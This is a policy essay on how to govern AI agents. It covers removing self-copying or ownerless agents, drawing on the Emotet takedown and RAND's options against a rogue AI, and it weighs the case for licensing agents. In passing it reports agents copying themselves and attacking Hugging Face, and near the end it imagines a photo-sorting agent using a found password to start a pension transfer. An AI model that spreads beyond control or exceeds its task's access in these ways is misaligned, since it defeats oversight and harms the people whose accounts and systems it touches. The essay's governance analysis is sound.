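2. On about 26 January 2021 a foreign police force replaced the Emotet file on servers in its own country with a file that police had made. Makologics, which quotes the FBI's affidavit, identifies the force as Germany's federal police.
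3. Infected computers received the police file as an update and began to contact servers run by the German police, as Vumetric's *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update* (2021) describes. The police redirected more than 50,000 systems in this way to collect evidence.
4. Ukrainian police raided a flat, took computer equipment and arrested two people, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.
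5. On 25 April the police file uninstalled Emotet from the computers that had received it.

The owners of those computers had not agreed to this. German police presented the removal as part of a criminal investigation, which is an awkward basis for changing the software of people who are not suspects. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* notes that the security company Malwarebytes wrote of the "thorniness" of police sending code through a botnet.

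BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* quotes a carefully worded American statement that foreign officers, "not FBI agents", had replaced the file. When the FBI itself wanted to delete malicious files from hundreds of hacked email servers in the United States that April, it obtained a warrant from a federal court in Texas, which took the place of the owners' consent.

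The clean-up did not remove other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet, as CPO Magazine pointed out. Emotet itself returned in November 2021.

An ownerless agent could be harder to remove than Emotet. Police could reach so many copies of Emotet with one file because the copies took updates from central servers. Each copy in Air and colleagues' chain had its own model and could run without a central server, so police would have to deal with every machine separately. An agent might also react to attempts at removal in ways its designers had not programmed. There may also be nobody to arrest, in which case penalties have no deterrent effect, though they might deter a company that weighs them against its gains.

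In another respect the agent is the easier target, because investigators would have fewer machines to search, at least until much smaller models can copy themselves. The largest model that copied itself in the Palisade study took up about 119 gigabytes and needed two expensive chips, while Emotet could arrive by email and run on an ordinary office computer.

### RAND's last resorts

A much worse case is an AI system that has already spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

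| Option | Intended effect | Costs and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear explosions in space** | Electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics and power supply that the AI needs. | Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. They could wreck power grids and provoke nuclear retaliation, while buildings might shield the data centres. |
| **A global internet shutdown** | The AI spreads more slowly and its copies cannot coordinate. | Finance, public safety and infrastructure would suffer. The internet has too many routes to close completely, and copies already running would survive. |
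| **Software that fights the AI** | Some programs delete the copies, or others use up the computing that they need. | Nobody has built it. It might lose to a more capable AI or escape human control itself. |

Vermeer doubts that any of these would work reliably, and recommends preventing such a crisis and planning for one with other countries. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. His doubts therefore do not cover an agent running on a few known servers, which a hosting company could switch off.

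RAND has also studied how officials might choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which four groups played the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack. At first they did not know who was responsible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that mistook an ownerless agent for a foreign state's weapon could retaliate against a country that had done nothing. The players asked for faster technical analysis, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. The exercises can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is, because their designers assumed that the agents had already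 spread.

### A service that nobody runs

Suppose a retired nurse builds an agent that matches volunteer drivers with ten dialysis patients in a rural area. It arranges 60 journeys a week. When she dies, a prepaid account keeps paying for the server and the model. Her family does not know about the agent, and the patients know only its phone number.

For a few weeks nobody notices a difference. Then the clinic changes its opening hours, and there is no one to correct the agent's records. The hosting company could switch the agent off at once, but doing so on a Monday morning would cause patients to miss treatment they cannot safely postpone. If the company left the agent running, patients would depend on a service that grows less accurate every month.

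The nurse's executor could discover the account and take it over, and would then answer for the agent. If no executor appears, a court could appoint a caretaker, much as courts appoint administrators to run insolvent companies. The caretaker would tell patients and drivers what had happened, correct the records and stop accepting new patients. She would then either find a permanent operator or move the journeys to the local health service and switch the agent off. She would need legal authority to see the patients' details, and the hosting company would need protection from being sued for handing them over.

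Existing property law covers only part of this. If the nurse had run the service through an English company that later dissolved, the company's property would normally pass to the Crown, but owning the account would not oblige the Crown to organise lifts to hospital.

The caretaker could let the agent run for another month if its only problem was a few outdated phone numbers. If it was sending patients to the wrong clinic, she should stop it the same day, after saving the list of journeys and phoning all ten patients.

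A caretaker could do much less with a self-sustaining version that had copied itself onto other people's servers, because there would be no account to take over. The health service would have to arrange the journeys itself and then ask the hosts to remove the copies. Ten patients could go by taxi, so the owners of the hacked servers should not have to wait long for the removal.

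## Should AI agents need a licence? The argument premise by premise

If the nurse had needed a licence for her agent, an official could have asked her in advance who would take over if she died. That would have protected her patients, but she might also have decided not to build the agent at all because of the paperwork. Some work, such as driving and arranging loans, already requires a licence, whether a person or a machine does it. Whether AI agents should also need their own licence is a separate question, and governments have mostly debated licensing the models that agents run on.

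### Four premises

The case for a licence can be set out as follows:

1. Some deployments of agents can do harm that the threat of liability does not deter and that compensation cannot repair.
2. An authority can tell acceptable deployments from unacceptable ones beforehand.
3. The authority can find and stop unlicensed deployments.
4. The harm that licensing prevents exceeds its cost in delay, market concentration and lost use.
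5. *Conclusion:* the law should require a licence for the deployments in premise 1.

The second and third premises do not have to hold in every case, because an authority could miss some dangerous agents and still prevent enough harm to justify the cost. The argument does not support licensing every agent, because its conclusion covers only the deployments in the first premise.

Comparing licensing only with having no rules can make the fourth premise look stronger than it is. Licensing could be better than no rules and still be the wrong policy if compulsory insurance would prevent most of the same harm more cheaply.

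### Proposals since 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he supported licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes him endorsing "pre-deployment risk assessments" and licences like those in other high-risk industries. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, also told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which a developer could hold a licence only if it managed risks, tested models before release, governed its data and reported harmful incidents.

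In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. They thought a deployment licence alone might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Such a licence would not have covered the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running them internally. Anderljung and colleagues also thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

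By June 2026 OpenAI wanted something weaker than a licence. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published a competing framework that included ways to block or deter dangerous deployments.

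In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. Such a gate would amount to a licence only if an official could use it to block deployment.

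Members of Congress have also proposed several schemes. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the strictest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of a draft by Senate negotiators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act in the House.

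| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** (Sanders and Casar) | Get authorisation to develop an advanced model and approval to deploy it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| **Senate negotiators' draft** | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | The government, subject to a challenge in federal court |
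| **FRONTIER Act** | Report incidents, undergo audits and keep assessing safety | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| **Anthropic's framework** | Publish risk reports and let an independent evaluator review them | An agency, possibly only through a court |
| **OpenAI's June blueprint** | Submit its most capable models to CAISI | Nobody, under the evaluation scheme |

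Only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly create a licence in the full sense. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, and some people who recklessly broke it could face up to 20 years in prison. The Senate draft might come close, depending on when officials had to decide, but its negotiators had published no text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

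Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take. Senator John Hickenlooper has named third-party evaluation as a priority, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A Republican president could still veto a bill.

### A licence that no law created

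The United States came close to licensing models in 2026 without passing a law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. As the Federation of American Scientists explains, the order invites developers to submit unreleased models for review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took this as a sign that the government was not singling Anthropic out. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

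*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but kept it secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The episode is better evidence about licensing than most of the proposals are, because something like licensing happened. It also shows licensing at its worst, without the published criteria or clear right of appeal that a statute could provide.

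### Harm that a lawsuit cannot put right

An employer can recover the price of a wrong plane ticket, or at least afford to lose it, but if an agent helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, no payment can restore the dead. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, says of the blueprint's reliance on liability that a judgment after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

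Liability can also fail to deter. Suppose an operator has €1 million, its agent could cause €1 billion of damage, and a precaution would lower the annual chance of this by one percentage point. The precaution is worth €10 million a year to the public but only €10,000 a year to the operator, which cannot lose more than it has. An operator that cared only about money would refuse to spend €20,000 a year on it.

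A critic could reply that few agents can do a billion euros of damage, and that the companies behind the most capable ones are rich enough to pay. This is a good reason to keep the licence narrow, but it does not refute the premise. Some losses cannot be made good with money, and an operator with little money can run a capable model that someone else released.

Recent proposals define the danger narrowly. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. Mehr News Agency, relaying Reuters, reports that a draft bill reflecting some of the framework's ideas would let the government halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or injuring more than 50 people. An AI agent that makes bookings would almost never reach that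 threshold.

### Judging an agent before it starts

To show with 95% confidence that an agent commits a serious fault in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs in a row without one. Even then, the result applies only to tasks like those in the test.

Critics doubt that good tests exist for the gravest dangers. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, that nobody has defined "severe risk" in OpenAI's blueprint, and that there are hardly any qualified auditors. Anthropic also accepts that there is not yet a mature field of independent evaluators. During the restrictions of June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get "licensed".

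Even a fairly good test produces many mistaken refusals when dangerous agents are rare. If 100 of 10,000 applications are for dangerous agents, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones would stop 90 dangerous agents and 495 safe ones, so about 85% of the refusals would be mistakes. That might be tolerable if each of the 90 could have shut down a hospital, but it would not be if they could only have overpaid for groceries.

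Supporters have two answers. The first is that officials can learn to test, and have started. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the June order rejects an "FDA for AI" but tells the government to build something such an agency would need, a benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

The other is to license a small task first. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman describes a licence for an AI system that provides primary care in a rural clinic. The system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat patients under supervision while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone.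 It would need renewal every year or two.

An exam designed for people may miss mistakes that only software makes, but the supervised period would catch some of them. No comparable exam exists for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list all the tasks it might be given. The second premise is therefore fairly strong for agents that do defined work, but weak for general-purpose agents.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the evaluators were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Delaying a safe model by a few weeks could do much less harm than automatically releasing an unsafe one. But if the authority could keep renewing its own extension, it could effectively ban a model by never finishing the evaluation.

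### Open models and unlicensed agents

Governments can easily stop a closed model whose developer is within reach, as the removal of Fable and Mythos showed. Khan estimates there are roughly five frontier developers, which is few enough for one agency to watch.

Openly released models are much harder to control. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best models by about three months on average. If that gap persisted and the law covered only closed models, refusing a licence would keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for about three months, until anybody could download an open model with similar abilities. People who wanted the capability for a crime would have the most reason to download it, while honest firms would wait for the licensed version.

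Supporters can reply that three months has some value. A bank could use the time to fix weaknesses that a new model had found in its software, though a hospital would struggle to prepare for a new pathogen that quickly. Supporters could also propose extending the licence to cover the release of weights, which a developer cannot undo. That would bind an American company but not necessarily one in China, and it would lose some of the benefits of open research.

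OpenAI opposes such an extension. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, the company wants national rules to apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and not to restrict open models. Khan calls the treatment of open models in OpenAI's June blueprint a gap in its coverage, because a developer cannot observe incidents on other people's computers.

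The objection is much weaker against a licence for a particular activity. An agent running on a downloaded model still needs a bank's cooperation to move a customer's savings, and the bank can ask to see the agent's licence. But the agent can attack badly protected servers without anyone's cooperation. Licensing would mostly delay the danger from such activities, while better security would protect the victims whether or not the attacker had a licence.

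### Delay, incumbents and political favour

GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for 12 days before Axios reported that officials had cleared it. One case is little evidence of the usual delay, and a small developer might wait longer than OpenAI. Agents also change often. If a provider updated its agent every two weeks and each version needed a 30-day review, two newer versions would be ready before the first review ended.

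Critics worry even more that licensing would favour the leading AI companies. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called Altman's proposal a "regulatory moat" that would burden competitors with compliance costs and help China catch up. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) also argued that licensing is impractical and anti-competitive, though it supported binding standards and a dedicated regulator. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would also be criticised as a way to lock in the company's dominance.

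The charge has a sound economic basis. A licence that cost every developer $500,000 would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company earning $500 million a year and 10% from one earning $5 million. Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller developers by covering only those that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

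Such a threshold protects a start-up only while it stays small. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up meets when it reaches the frontier. The government could reduce the cost by paying for the evaluations itself. A rule can also help large companies and still protect the public, so its supporters' motives don't determine whether it is good.

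Licensing also lets officials trade approval for favours. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports the scholar Kristian Stout's warning that even a voluntary review could favour incumbents and give later administrations too much leverage over developers. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The group still wants Congress to let presidents restrict dangerous models temporarily, with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

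Courts offer the most direct protection against favouritism. Under the draft bill that Reuters described, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval procedures can include enough safeguards for developers even if the US constitution protects a model's output as speech. A judge may be too slow to stop an agent already attacking a power grid, so Anthropic suggests allowing provisional measures that lapse unless a court upholds them.

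Whether the benefits outweigh all this depends on how likely a disaster is, which nobody knows. Suppose licensing costs society €20 million a year and would halve the chance of a €1 billion disaster. It pays for itself if that chance was above 4% a year. If compulsory insurance would already have prevented 30% of such disasters, licensing only raises the share prevented to 50%, and the yearly chance without either measure has to exceed 10%. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about this probability, and evidence about agents' current faults can narrow the range of estimates only a little.

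### Developer, model, agent, operator or activity

Legislators can attach a licence to at least five things, and the choice changes which premises are hard to defend.

| What needs the licence | What becomes easier | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Premise 3, because there are few companies to watch | Premise 2, because a careful company can still release a dangerous model |
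| **Model** | Premise 2 for dangerous abilities, because officials can test for them once | Premise 3, as soon as anyone can download the model |
| **Agent** | Premise 2, because a tester can see its tools and instructions | Premises 3 and 4, because agents are numerous and change often |
| **Operator** | Premise 3, because the authority knows whom to contact | Premise 2, because a competent person can run a faulty agent |
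| **Activity** | Premises 2 and 4, because the standard is specific and harmless uses stay free | Premise 3, because an agent can start the activity without telling anyone |

*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes a version of the operator licence, in which people would have to qualify before using some AI systems. It mainly targets malicious use and accidents inside organisations. One reader commented that the licence would more likely prevent competition than promote safety. A simpler weakness is that passing a test shows that a person knows how to use an agent safely but reveals little about whether she wants to.

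Licensing each agent has the advantage of coming closest to what people use, but it would be the most expensive option. An authority would have to decide whether Anna's thousand copies needed one licence or a thousand, and whether changing an agent's prompt made it a new agent.

Activity is the best basis for most licences. It lets the law focus on deployments where premise 1 is true, and regulators of medicine and finance already know what good work looks like. But an activity licence would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because breaking into a company is not a licensed service. The few models capable of such attacks need a separate control at the developer that also covers internal use. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide that control without requiring permission for every release, which makes them easier to justify while tests are weak.

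### Insurers, registers and payment firms

Compulsory insurance would strengthen liability where an operator has little money. In the earlier example, an insurer covering the first €50 million of damage would gain €500,000 a year from the precaution, fifty times as much as the operator. The insurer could require the precaution or charge operators more if they didn't take it. Its gain would still be only a twentieth of the public's, because the damage could reach €1 billion.

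Compulsory insurance also depends on the second premise. An operator that nobody would insure could not lawfully start, so insurers would in effect decide who gets a licence. They would have to distinguish good agents from bad ones with little claims history, but they would lose money when they were wrong, which officials usually don't.

Hawley, one of the senators who proposed licensing in 2023, is also sponsoring a liability bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Senator Chris Murphy. Crowell & Moring lists it among the bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. That would help a company such as Hugging Face, but only after the attack.

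Voluntary registration offers a reward for good conduct. Werbach would offer limited liability, and he expects his register and the insurance market it supports to sustain each other without a government mandate. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, formally introduced in July as S. 5051 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), would give registered providers access to large platforms. Neither reward would attract an operator whose agent steals, so registration works better for organising honest agents than for defending against dangerous ones.

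Payment firms could exclude some unlicensed agents. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell proposes a private licensor called BISA, modelled on Visa. A person would prove her identity to BISA, receive a licence for her agent and be responsible for what it bought. An airline selling her a ticket through the agent would have to check the licence, and BISA could revoke it after fraud or shut down a hacked agent. An agent that fills in forms or helps to correct code would not need a licence. A company with 100,000 agents could use a corporate licence for those that make high-value transactions.

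Bovell's scheme makes the third premise easier to meet, since an unlicensed agent could not pay. But money is an incomplete measure of danger. Bovell would exempt an agent that reviews résumés, although the EU treats using AI to choose between job applicants as high-risk. A private licensor could also exclude competitors as easily as a public one, and a small shop that depended on the licensor might have no court to appeal to.

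Hosting companies could set similar conditions, such as a verified customer, a spending limit and a contact who can stop the agent. These would apply even to an agent that never buys anything, provided it runs on a rented server. Someone running an agent on a powerful computer at home could avoid both kinds of firm, so private conditions can replace a licence for ordinary purchases but not for the most serious risks.

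### One program, two jobs

A family and a pension scheme install copies of the same agent, with identical code and the same model. The family's copy sorts photographs into albums, and the pension scheme's moves €2 billion between investments for its 40,000 members.

The photograph sorter can do small but irreparable harm, because no court can restore a deleted picture of a dead grandmother. If irreparable harm were enough to require a licence, the family would need one. But the argument fails at premise 4, because backups cost very little compared with inspecting every photograph sorter.

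All four premises hold fairly well for the pension agent. A transfer that lost 1% of the fund would cost €20 million, or €500 per member, and a small management company might be unable to repay it. An authority could test the agent on past market data, cap each transfer and require a second approval above the cap. The bank that holds the assets could reject instructions from an unlicensed agent. A few weeks' delay would do little harm to a fund that invests for decades.

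That does not make a new AI licence necessary. Managing other people's pensions usually needs financial authorisation already, so the existing regulator could make testing the agent a condition of that authorisation. Lawmakers could also reserve some steps for people. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Such a list might let the agent rebalance the fund each week but require a human trustee to sign any change of investment policy.

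A licence for the model would treat both copies alike. That is a mistake if the danger is a bad investment, which only one copy can make, but sensible if the model can break into banks, because the family's copy could do so too.

The family's copy might also end up doing a different job by accident. Suppose one photograph shows a letter containing the grandfather's pension password. The family has told the agent to "sort out the paperwork as well", so it logs in and starts a transfer. An official who approved it as a photograph sorter could hardly have foreseen this, and its code would have looked the same as the pension scheme's. The pension provider could still prevent the loss by asking the grandfather to confirm the transfer on his own phone.
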